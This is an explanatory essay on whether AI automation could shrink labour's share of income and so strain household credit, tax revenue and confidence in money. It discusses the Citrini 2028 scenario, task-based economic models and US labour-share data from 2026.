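# Whether AI-driven labour displacement could erode the economic basis of money and public trust in markets

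## The claim, and what wages do for money, credit and the state

Wages are the main income of most households in rich countries. People use them to cover living costs, repay mortgages and card balances, and pay tax. Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century about what happens to workers when machines take over their jobs. A newer worry is what would happen to lenders, governments and the currency if artificial intelligence moved a large share of income from workers to the owners of companies, computers and land.

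The worry runs as a chain:

1. Firms use AI to do work that they used to pay people for.
2. The labour share falls. This is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners as profit, interest and rent.
3. Households that lived on wages spend less and struggle to repay their loans.
4. Tax revenue falls, just as more people need help from the government.
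5. People lose confidence in money and in markets.

Economists can model and measure the first four links fairly well. The fifth is much less developed, and even the best-known version of the argument does not extend to it.

### The Citrini scenario

That version is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay that the small investment research firm Citrini (2026) published on 22 February 2026. It takes the form of an investor memo dated 30 June 2028. James Van Geelen, the firm's founder, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, according to Brady (2026) in *The viral ‘Ghost GDP’ essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*. The preface calls it a scenario, not a prediction. The two men invented everything in it that happens after February 2026, including the news headlines.

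The story starts in software. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, become good enough at coding that companies can build for themselves the software they used to rent. Software firms lose pricing power, cut staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers are cutting staff too, and a software firm that charges per user loses 15% of its licences when a client lays off 15% of its workforce. Then every business with a large office payroll does the same. Laid-off workers spend less, sales weaken, and firms protect their margins by buying more AI. By June 2028 unemployment has reached 10.2%, the S&P 500 index of large US companies stands 38% below its peak of October 2026, and the labour share has dropped from 56% in 2024 to 46%. (The level depends on which statistical series one uses.)

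In this scenario, the damage is large because the people who lose their jobs earn well. Citrini Research says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, and guesses that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. The drop in spending is also delayed, because these households can draw on their savings for two or three quarters before cutting back.

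The trouble then spreads through two credit markets, the larger of which is the US mortgage market, at about $13 trillion. A lender granting a thirty-year mortgage assumes the borrower will keep earning roughly the same income. In 2008 many loans had gone to people who could never afford them, whereas Citrini's borrowers have excellent credit records and put 20% down, and their incomes collapse afterwards. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, summarised this as a warning that the mortgage market would fracture. The memo's claim is slightly weaker. House prices are down 11% in San Francisco, but late payments remain well below 2008 levels, and the mortgage crisis is still a threat at the date of writing.

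The other market is private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds and insurers outside banks and public bond markets. Citrini says it grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to over $2.5 trillion by 2026, with much of the money lent to software companies that private-equity firms bought with debt. Citrini disputes the usual view that the market can survive losses on these loans because investors have locked up their money for years and cannot withdraw it quickly. It says the big fund managers bought life insurers and put policyholders' savings into the same loans. When the loans default, regulators demand that the insurers hold more capital, which they have to raise or get by selling assets in a falling market.

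The post that launched the essay drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones 1.7%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

Other news may also have moved prices that Monday. President Trump had raised a new tariff from 10% to 15% over the weekend, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). The day's worst fall among well-known companies, 13% at IBM, followed an announcement by the AI company Anthropic about modernising old software. The pattern of falls across companies fits the essay better than the fall in the index does. The fund managers KKR and Ares fell 8.9% and 7.0%, and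 the card companies Capital One and American Express fell 8.8% and 7.2%, according to the market summary *Stock Market Update*. But fund managers' shares were already under pressure because another private lender, Blue Owl, had restricted withdrawals the week before. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, noticed that companies named in the essay had fallen especially sharply, but still thought its central mechanism, a financial crash that starts from a rise in productivity, was implausible. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The sell-off is evidence of what investors feared that day, but very weak evidence about whether wages will collapse.

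Nine months later the US labour market looked soft, but nothing like the memo's ending. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers cut 6,000 jobs, where forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (Scripps News, 2026, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*). The unemployment rate still fell, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Hourly pay had risen 3% over the year and prices 3.7%, so an hour's work bought less. Citrini had also imagined real wages falling in 2026, but an overall figure like this cannot show whether AI was the cause. The memo's scenario also heads towards falling prices, whereas actual prices were rising 3.7% a year.

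### Why every dollar of output is someone's income

Economists picture an economy as a circular flow. Firms pay households for their work and capital, and households spend that money on what firms make. Some of the money returns to firms indirectly, through taxes and government spending, savings that finance investment, or foreign trade.

Suppose a baker sells a loaf for $4. She pays $2 in wages, $1 for flour and 40 cents in rent, and keeps 60 cents as profit. The dollar for flour divides in the same way among the miller, the farmer and their workers. Follow every payment back far enough and the incomes add up to $4. If the loaf goes unsold, statisticians count it as an investment by the baker in her own stock, so the books still balance. For a whole economy:

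output = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

output = wages + profit, interest and rent + taxes on production (less subsidies)

The two lines are equal by definition, with profit measured before any allowance for wear and tear on equipment.

The essay's most famous phrase is "ghost GDP", Citrini's term for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Taken literally, ghost GDP cannot exist, because somebody earned the income from any output the accounts include. RCM Alternatives' *When Skynet Writes a Substack* (2026) relays a similar rebuttal, that output cannot keep rising while total demand collapses.

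But the identity also holds in a depression, when output, income and spending are all lower, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Aggregate demand, the total spending of households, firms, government and foreigners, sets their level, and it depends on what people do with their income.

In one of Citrini's examples, a company spends $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI. It then cuts staff spending to $70 million and raises AI spending to $20 million, and produces as much as before. Workers lose $30 million, but all of it is still somebody's income. AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million becomes profit, unless competition forces the company to cut its prices.

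A household's marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that it spends. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the workers would have spent 80 cents of each dollar, and that the owners who now receive the $30 million spend 40 cents. The workers' consumption falls by $24 million and the owners' rises by $12 million, so total consumption falls by $12 million and saving rises by the same amount. If someone borrows or invests that sum, for instance to build a data centre, total spending holds up. If nobody does, firms sell less and produce less, and income falls until people no longer want to save the extra amount.

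The argument therefore depends on where the extra saving goes, and some details of the memo's own scenario weaken it. Companies reinvest record profits in computing, and the largest technology firms still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres during the slump. That spending would offset some of the lost demand. Citrini's argument requires consumption to fall by more than this investment, which is possible, but the memo never compares the two.

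### How a salary ends up behind a bank deposit

When a bank grants a $300,000 mortgage, it creates new money rather than lending out someone else's savings. It records the loan as an asset and credits $300,000 to a deposit account, which is a debt the bank owes to the account holder. The borrower uses the deposit to pay the seller of the house, who can then spend it like any other money. Such deposits, called bank money, make up most of the money in a modern economy. As the borrower pays down the loan from her salary, deposits shrink by the same amount as the loan.

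Banks cannot do this without limit. They need borrowers who look able to repay (which is why they ask for payslips), enough shareholder capital to absorb losses, and the means to settle payments with other banks.

If the borrower loses her job and stops paying, the seller keeps the deposit and the bank's shareholders bear the loss. A bank with less capital tends to lend less, so mass default can shrink the stock of deposits indirectly, as banks make fewer new loans while other borrowers keep repaying old ones. It can also cause banks to fail, leaving depositors to rely on the deposit insurer. Private credit funds, by contrast, create no deposits when they lend, because they lend money that investors have already handed over. If software companies defaulted on loans from these funds, the losses would hurt savers and insurers first, and would affect the money supply mainly through whatever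 the funds had borrowed from banks.

A central bank, such as the US Federal Reserve, supports this system. It issues cash and the reserves that banks use to pay one another, lends to banks during panics, and sets a short-term interest rate that other rates tend to follow. When spending is weak, it cuts the rate to make borrowing cheaper for households and firms.

How far a central bank has to cut interest rates depends on the natural rate, which is the real interest rate (after subtracting expected inflation) at which saving equals investment with full employment. AI could plausibly push the natural rate down by shifting income towards people who save more, and at the same time push it up by prompting a rush to build data centres, so even the direction of the change is unclear. In Citrini's scenario, bond investors bet on a fall, and the yield on ten-year US government debt drops from 4.3%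 to 3.2% in four months.

A large enough fall in the natural rate of interest would bring the policy rate to the zero lower bound. Cash pays no interest but keeps its face value, so savers would rather hold cash than accept a rate well below zero, which limits how far the central bank can usefully cut. If expected inflation is 2% and the natural rate is −3%, full employment requires a policy rate of −1%. If the central bank stops at zero, the real rate is −2%, one percentage point too high, and people try to save more than firms want to invest.

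### The four things that rest on wages

Wages fund most consumer spending and service most household debt. They also supply tax revenue and keep the price level steady, though the memo covers tax revenue in much more detail than the price level.

Citrini describes the US federal revenue base as "essentially a tax on human time", because most revenue comes from income and payroll taxes. In its scenario, federal receipts are 12% below official projections by early 2028, while the cost of benefits rises. Companies still make profits, which the government could tax more heavily, so the link between wages and revenue depends on law as well as economics. Politicians in the scenario debate a tax on AI computing and a state-owned investment fund that would pay households a dividend from its returns, but they have passed neither by the time the memo ends.

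Wages affect prices through costs. Pay is a large part of what most goods and services cost to produce, and employers change it slowly, often once a year. If pay rises 3% and output per hour rises 2%, the labour cost of each unit of output rises by about 1%, which gives firms a reason to raise prices. Central banks watch unit labour costs because they move less erratically than oil or food prices. If machines did most of the work, production costs would depend less on pay and more on the prices of computing, energy and land. Inflation might then be harder to predict, though this alone would not make it higher.

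### Four outcomes that need separate evidence

People who worry about AI's effect on money tend to treat several problems as one. Each can happen without the others, and each shows up in different data.

| Outcome | What happens | Where the evidence would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | Output and employment fall across the economy for months or longer | Spending, production, hours worked, job losses |
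| Fiscal shortfall | Revenue falls behind what the government has promised to spend | Tax receipts by source, benefit costs, interest on public debt |
| Loss of money's value | A unit of currency buys much less, at home or abroad | Inflation, exchange rates, savers moving into other assets |
| Loss of public consent | People stop accepting the rules by which markets share out income | Surveys, votes, protests, refusal to pay taxes or debts |

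The first outcome is already distinct from the third in the November 2026 figures. Prices were rising faster than pay while unemployment stood at 4.0%, so money was losing some of its value without mass unemployment.

The Citrini memo describes a recession and a fiscal shortfall at length, but not a loss of the dollar's value. It warns of a deflationary spiral, in which each dollar would buy more. It also states that the United States will not default, because it prints the currency in which it borrows. The only currency that falls in the memo's scenario is the Indian rupee, which loses 18% against the dollar in four months because of a collapse in India's exports of software services, which had been paying for its imports. The claim that falling wages would make money worthless needs a further argument about why people accept money at all, and economists disagree about why they do.

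The scenario briefly touches on public consent. By 2028, faith in the government's ability to organise a rescue has dwindled, and demonstrators block the entrances to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks. They are angry at the AI companies and the people who got rich from them, but nobody in the scenario refuses to take dollars.

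## How automation moves income from workers to owners of capital

In Citrini's memo, the labour share falls from 56% to 46% in about four years. Yet firms have been replacing workers with machines for two centuries, and the split of US income between labour and capital stayed fairly steady for most of the twentieth century. Any account of how AI will affect the labour share also has to explain why earlier machines affected it so little.

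### Tasks, and who does them most cheaply

Most recent work starts from a 2018 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They treat production as a list of tasks rather than jobs. A bookkeeper's job, for instance, includes both entering receipts and persuading clients to hand them over. The model assumes that people can do every task, while machines can do only some of them at any given time.

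When a machine can do a worker's task, the firm picks whichever of the two is cheaper per unit of work. Suppose a bookkeeper costs $30 an hour and enters 60 receipts an hour, or 50 cents per receipt. Software that costs $10 an hour and enters 200 receipts does the job for 5 cents each, so the firm buys the software. If the software entered only 10 receipts an hour, each would cost $1 and the bookkeeper would keep the work. A machine can therefore be capable of a task for years before anyone automates it, and a drop in the price of computing can make many tasks cheaper to automate at once.

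Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, use a particularly simple version of the model. Buyers spend the same amount on every task, so when a task gets cheaper they buy proportionally more of it. Firms automate a share J of the tasks. Owners of the machines then collect a share J of all income, and workers get the rest:

labour share = 1 − J

If J is 40%, the labour share is 60%. If better AI raises J to 45%, the labour share drops to 55%. This is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did.

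Automation also has a productivity effect. It lowers costs, so the economy produces more with the same people and machines, and some of the extra income pays for tasks that people still do. The size of this effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. If a bookkeeper costs 50 cents per receipt, software that does the job for 5 cents frees 45 cents for other uses, while software that does it for 49 cents puts the same bookkeepers out of work but frees only 1 cent.

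Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that a firm gains nothing at first if it adopts a machine as soon as the machine matches the cost of a worker. The gain comes later, because machines improve at the task faster than people do, by an estimated 3 percentage points or more a year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the private sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in which year, a step they call heroic, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The timing matters more here, because workers can be displaced before most of the productivity growth that is supposed to compensate for their displacement.

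The remaining force is the reinstatement effect, the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and firms have automated 40. AI takes over another 10, and the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. Then 25 new tasks appear, all of them for people. Machines now do 50 of 125 tasks, or 40%, and the labour share returns to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggested that the labour share may have held steady in the twentieth century because people invented new tasks about as fast as firms automated old ones.

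New kinds of work help workers only if machines cannot do them too. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) doubt that new work will stay out of machines' reach. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.) They divide work into much smaller pieces, such as reading a text or deciding whether to try again. Prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for AI systems, is a new occupation, but people were doing every piece of it long before. If new jobs only recombine old pieces, a machine that has mastered the pieces can do a new job as soon as it exists. One of the main disagreements among the forecasts below is whether the reinstatement effect will survive AI.

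### A smaller share of a larger economy

Total wages are the labour share multiplied by output, so they can rise while the share falls.

Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and AI cuts the labour share from 60% to 45%. For total wages to stay at 60, output has to grow by a third, to about 133 (60 ÷ 0.45). If it grows by 30%, total wages fall to 58.5. If it grows by 50%, they rise to 67.5, while the income of capital owners more than doubles, from 40 to 82.5.

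The same division works for any scenario. In Citrini's recession, output would have to grow by 22% to keep total wages level. Fornaro and Wolf simulate a much milder case, in which J rises from 0.40 to 0.43 and the economy's potential output eventually rises by 10%. Workers need growth of a little over 5% to break even, so they end up with about 4.5% more than they started with. Their consumption still falls at first, even with the central bank keeping everyone employed, because the labour share drops quickly while the economy needs years to build the equipment that raises output.

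Keeping total wages from falling is also a low standard. An economy that grows 2% a year becomes a third larger in about fifteen years, even without AI. If the labour share fell from 60% to 45% over those years, total wages would end where they began, but they would be a quarter lower than if the share had stayed at 60%.

Total wages also do not show how pay is divided among workers. In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh let workers differ in how easily machines can replace them. A shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns ever more, while automation devalues the work of the majority. Total wages can look healthy in such an economy, but a bank's loan to one of the majority can still go bad because repayment depends on that borrower's own salary.

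### Substitutes and complements

The labour share equals 1 − J only if spending on each task stays fixed. Otherwise it also depends on how easily the economy can switch between what machines do and what people do, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of renting machines and firms respond by using 2% more capital per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5.

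Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derive a formula that covers all these cases. With K for the stock of capital, L for the amount of labour and J, as before, for the automated share of tasks, it reads:

capital share ÷ labour share = [J ÷ (1 − J)]^(1/σ) × (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

When σ is 1, the second term disappears and the simple rule applies again. Otherwise, the capital share also depends on the amount of capital. For example, suppose the capital share starts at 40% and capital per worker doubles while J stays the same. If σ is 2, the exponent on K ÷ L is one half, and the capital share rises to about 49%. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and the capital share falls to 25%.

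Adding machines always reduces what each machine earns. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above one, earnings per machine fall only a little because firms can use the new machines in place of people, and the increase in the number of machines outweighs the fall. New machines are of limited use without people to do the remaining work when σ is below one, so earnings per machine drop steeply and labour becomes scarce relative to machines. Capital's share of income can therefore keep rising if σ is above one, as long as owners save and reinvest. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel base their argument that ownership of capital will become concentrated on this premise.

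The evidence on σ is mixed. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Young of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, while *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats a value above one between AI and labour as empirically well supported. Both could be right, because they concern different machines. A lorry is useless without a driver, whereas a self-driving system replaces the driver. Firms can also do little about expensive labour while the set of automated tasks is fixed, but over time they automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute than the task-level figure implies. A low estimate from past data is therefore weak evidence about how easily AI can replace labour.

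In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI lowers labour's share of income whenever σ exceeds one, but it lowers wages only when σ exceeds a second, higher threshold. In the version fitted to data, σ lies between the two thresholds, so wages rise, but output grows faster and labour's share falls.

### From a few tasks to all of them

Economists who share this framework still reach very different conclusions about AI, mostly because they disagree widely about how much work machines will take over.

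At the cautious end, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.75%. With his own inputs, productivity growth rises by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. Fornaro and Wolf report that this would raise the capital share by 0.3 percentage points, and output by about 1% in the long run. Starting from a labour share of 60%, total wages would be about half a percent higher, so AI of this kind does not threaten a currency.

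The multiplication is hard to fault, but the result depends on the two numbers multiplied. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his figure. Both calculations use estimates of what AI could do at the time. Models have improved greatly since, so the fraction of tasks affected is almost certainly larger now.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, relies instead on the reinstatement effect. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (May 2026) argues that displaced workers will move into new occupations, some created by AI, as workers did after the arrival of industrial machinery and the computer. It notes that the US labour share mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023.

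History supports the claim about re-employment better than the claim about the labour share. A laid-off programmer who finds work as a delivery driver counts as re-employed, but if enough people make similar moves, wages shrink as a share of output while unemployment stays low. Every earlier machine also left people with a wide range of tasks they did better than the machine. Korinek and Suh's objection about recombined tasks concerns this point, and it can't be answered with a seventy-year record that doesn't include AGI. ITIF's argument is strong if AI remains a tool with large gaps in its abilities, but much weaker if those gaps close.

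Aghion and colleagues show that labour can keep a large share of income even if very few tasks are left for humans. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below one, and that firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so automation approaches 100% without reaching it. As machines make more goods, those goods become cheap. People buy somewhat more of them, but not enough to offset the fall in price, so a growing share of spending goes to whatever still needs a human. Farming's share of the economy shrank in this way as machines took over more of the work. In their simulation, the capital share rises from zero and levels off at about a third, so workers still earn around two-thirds of all income even as the fraction of tasks they perform approaches zero.

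The weak-link argument holds that total output can never run far ahead of the tasks humans do. Jones and Tonetti give the extreme case, in which the economy has an infinite supply of every task except one, and output still cannot exceed the supply of that one. The argument protects workers only while at least one essential task cannot be automated. It also needs σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to stay below one. Above one, buyers would switch from expensive human tasks to cheap automated ones. Aghion and colleagues concede that, even within their own assumptions, economists do not know enough to say whether automation will outpace the accumulation of capital.

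*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) raises the further difficulty that doing weak-link tasks, the ones machines are bad at, may help to automate them. When tasks complement one another, the economy does more of this work, for which data is scarce. Doing more of it generates data that improves AI at the same tasks. In this model, workers gain for a while, but their wages stagnate in the long run. Complementarity therefore eventually harms workers, whereas it protects them in the model by Aghion and colleagues.

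Korinek and Suh consider what happens to wages if machines become able to do every task. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine would need for each one. Because the human brain has finite capacity, they reason, there may be a limit to the computing power any human task requires, and machines that keep improving will reach it. In their model, wages first rise with automation and then fall, and the fall can begin before automation is complete. As long as capital is plentiful relative to the tasks it can do, people work only on the tasks machines can't do, and labour is scarce. Once too few of those tasks remain to employ everyone, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and then nobody earns more than it costs to use a machine.

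Wages can switch abruptly from rising to falling. In one of their examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and σ is 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, but from about 83% they fall by about 85%. The wage gains during the first four-fifths of automation in that economy would therefore be a poor guide to how workers fare later.

Korinek has since gone further with Lee Lockwood, describing a scenario in which AI surpasses people in all but a negligible set of jobs and labour's share of income goes to zero, according to Weinzierl (2025) in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*. Weinzierl replies that a higher capital share need not reduce what workers earn in dollars, provided that output booms and people still find something useful to do.

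In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) proves that reply in a model where AI can eventually do all work, given enough compute (computing capacity), and compute grows without limit. An hour of human work is then worth the compute needed to do the same work. Suppose everyone's skills together equal 100 units of compute. Workers earn half of all income if data centres hold another 100 units, and 1% if they hold 9,900, but their pay is the same in both cases. The labour share falls towards zero because the rest of the economy grows, while wages stay positive because compute, however abundant, always has another use.

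Restrepo also proves that if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages cannot end up below their level before AGI. Otherwise, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what people used to produce, which would be worth more than they were earning outside. But workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts this but thinks the danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of these resources. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, adding a fixed resource such as minerals, which earns 10% of income, makes wages peak after about ten years, even at a historically normal pace of automation.

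Restrepo's guarantee and Korinek and Suh's collapse are closely related results. Restrepo's guarantee is that wages will not fall below their level in an economy with no compute, where people do all the work. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages also never fall below their level before any automation, and full automation returns them to that level. They call this a collapse because today's workers earn far more than that, thanks to the machines they already work with. With the parameters of their simulations, the wage ends up about 64% below where it starts. Restrepo's result therefore does not imply that pay will stay at its 2026 level.

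Neither model deals with who owns the machines. Korinek and Suh assume a single household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it grows richer even as its wages collapse. The damage to borrowers and taxpayers arises because real households own very unequal amounts of capital.

### Why speed matters

If people work for about forty years, roughly 2.5% of an occupation's members retire each year. The occupation can then shrink by 2% a year without layoffs if employers hire fewer beginners. The loss falls on young people who would have entered it, and most of them can train for something else before they have a mortgage. If the occupation has to shrink by 20% in one year, employers must lay off more than a sixth of the staff, including people who took on debts when their salaries looked safe.

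Speed also changes the level of wages, because capital takes time to build. Automation pulls wages down as it displaces people, while new capital pushes them up by making the remaining human work scarcer. Korinek and Suh call this a race, and simulate it at four speeds:

| Scenario | How fast firms can automate | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
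| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

Where some tasks always remain for workers, the model's formulas give a limit on how fast automation can go before it harms wages. With the values used in the simulations, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until firms are automating 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, going faster slows wage growth, and above 18% wages fall to the floor and stay there. These percentages come from an illustrative economy whose capital stock can itself grow by 18% a year, and they are not forecasts. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) makes the general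 point, which does not depend on these percentages, that wages may decline if automation goes too fast, even if machines never take over everything.

Restrepo argues that the speed of automation depends on whether compute or algorithms are in short supply. If compute is scarce, firms know how to automate tasks before they can afford to. They automate the most profitable ones first, and workers move to other tasks gradually. Total wages rise throughout, although wages for a particular skill can fall for a time. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the obstacle, each breakthrough spreads at once. Employment in the affected tasks drops suddenly, and when AI masters the last task a skill was useful for, people with that skill lose the entire wage premium they earned for being irreplaceable. Even total wages can fall suddenly. He expects the real path to mix the two.

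The bout of automation is the most awkward case for lenders because wages eventually recover, as capital catches up and labour becomes scarce again, but only after about nine years. Citrini's well-paid households could live on their savings for only two or three quarters.

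## What the data show about labour's share and AI job losses

Economists disagree about what AI will do to the labour share, but in the United States that share is already about as low as it has ever been. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the sum of all incomes from production, in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). In the official annual series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, the share fell from 53.0% in 2021 to 50.9% in 2025.

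International Business Times also reports that labour's share is on track to be below half in 2026. That would be the second such year since records began in 1929, not the first as the article says, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis table puts the share at 49.5% in 1929 itself. The share then rose to 52.9% by 1932, during the Great Depression, because profits collapsed faster than wages, so a high labour share does not show that workers are doing well.

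A second official figure often appears in the same news stories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share at 53.0% for the same quarter, the lowest since that series began in 1947. The two agencies measure different things:

| | Bureau of Economic Analysis | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Income counted as labour's | Pay and benefits of employees | The same, plus an estimate for the self-employed |
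| Divided by | All income from production | Output of businesses outside farming, about 76% of GDP |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% | 53.0% |

A self-employed plumber's earnings are partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools. The first series counts none of these earnings as labour income. The second counts what the plumber would earn at the hourly pay of employees in the same sector. The second series also leaves out government and charities, where most of the output is wages, and owner-occupied homes, where almost none is. Small movements in either series deserve little weight. The bureau had announced 52.8% for the previous quarter in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, but revised national accounts have since raised that figure above the new "record low".

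The long-run fall in labour's share is much larger than any revision. Crosby (2026) points out in *A new low for American workers* that the bureau's share was 63.9% in early 2000. It has since fallen by about eleven percentage points, slightly more than in Citrini's scenario, but over 26 years instead of four. The bureau's indexes of costs and prices imply a share of about 54.5% in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, so roughly nine of the eleven points had been lost by then.

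The same indexes show that the labour share fell over the latest year because firms raised prices faster than their unit labour costs rose. The share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, unit labour costs rose 2.4% and prices 4.1%, which took the share from about 53.8% to 53.0%. Output per hour grew 2.1%, close to its average since 1947, so there is no sign yet of a productivity boom. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI. AI could still have displaced some workers without causing a boom, because automation that saves firms little adds little to output.

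### Why the share was falling before AI

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that labour's share of income had been falling since the early 1980s in most countries and industries. They attributed about half of the decline to capital goods, especially computers, becoming cheaper relative to consumer goods, which led firms to use more equipment and less labour. This explanation works only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, and they estimated it at about 1.25. If the true value is 0.4 to 0.5, as in the estimate that Jones and Tonetti cite, cheaper machines should have *raised* labour's share and something else must have lowered it. If Karabarbounis and Neiman are right, AI looks like the next cheap capital good and the decline should continue.

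Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, instead attributed the fall in labour's share to the growth of dominant firms. Suppose an industry has two firms of equal size, one paying 70% of its income to workers and the other 50%. The industry's labour share is 60%. If the second firm grows to three-quarters of the industry, the share falls to 55%, even though neither firm has replaced workers with machines. They found that most of the US decline came from this kind of shift between firms, and that the decline was larger in industries where sales had become more concentrated. AI could add to this shift by helping the largest firms grow, even without a displacement effect.

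Trade is a third possible cause of the decline in labour's share. If a manufacturer moves its assembly line to Mexico and keeps its patents and brand at home, the part of the business that remains in the United States pays a smaller share of its income in wages. The news site GDN Online lists this kind of globalisation and the weakening of trade unions as causes, and mentions AI only as a possible recent addition.

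Part of the decline in labour's share may also be an accounting artefact. Owners of many American medical practices, law firms and consultancies can take their income as profit instead of salary to lower their tax bill. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, in the newsletter econjared, reports that the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall to this reclassification. A dentist who makes the switch earns the same money for the same work, so to that extent the official decline overstates how much income has moved away from people who work.

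These explanations overlap, and economists have not settled how much each matters. In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the fall since the pandemic resembles what happened around earlier recessions and comes from the same forces within industries. Richard Audoly, one of the economists, told S&P Global (2026) that the share seems to be coming down "across all industries". If AI were the main cause, the fall should be much steeper in software and finance than in construction.

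Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, has nonetheless linked the decline in labour's share of income to AI and called the decline "the central economic issue of our time", according to ITIF's *The false panic over workers' declining share of income*. The paper disputes that it is cause for alarm.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Many factors affect the labour share, so changes in it cannot isolate the effect of one technology. Studies of employment can get closer by comparing occupations that AI could affect heavily with those it could not.

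The best-known American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes wages for other firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up and divides them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three. Eleven months earlier, the same calculation had given a shortfall of 15%.

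Workers over 25 show no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they see no widespread displacement.

The 19% compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it is not the fraction who lost work. If each group started with 100 young people and ten moved from exposed jobs to other jobs, the exposed group would be 18% smaller than the other (90 against 110), but everyone would still be employed. Something like this seems to have happened on a large scale, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

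The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Very little of it came from layoffs, and young people already in those jobs left or lost them less often than before. That limits the damage to lenders, since few new graduates have a mortgage. But Hyman and colleagues, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

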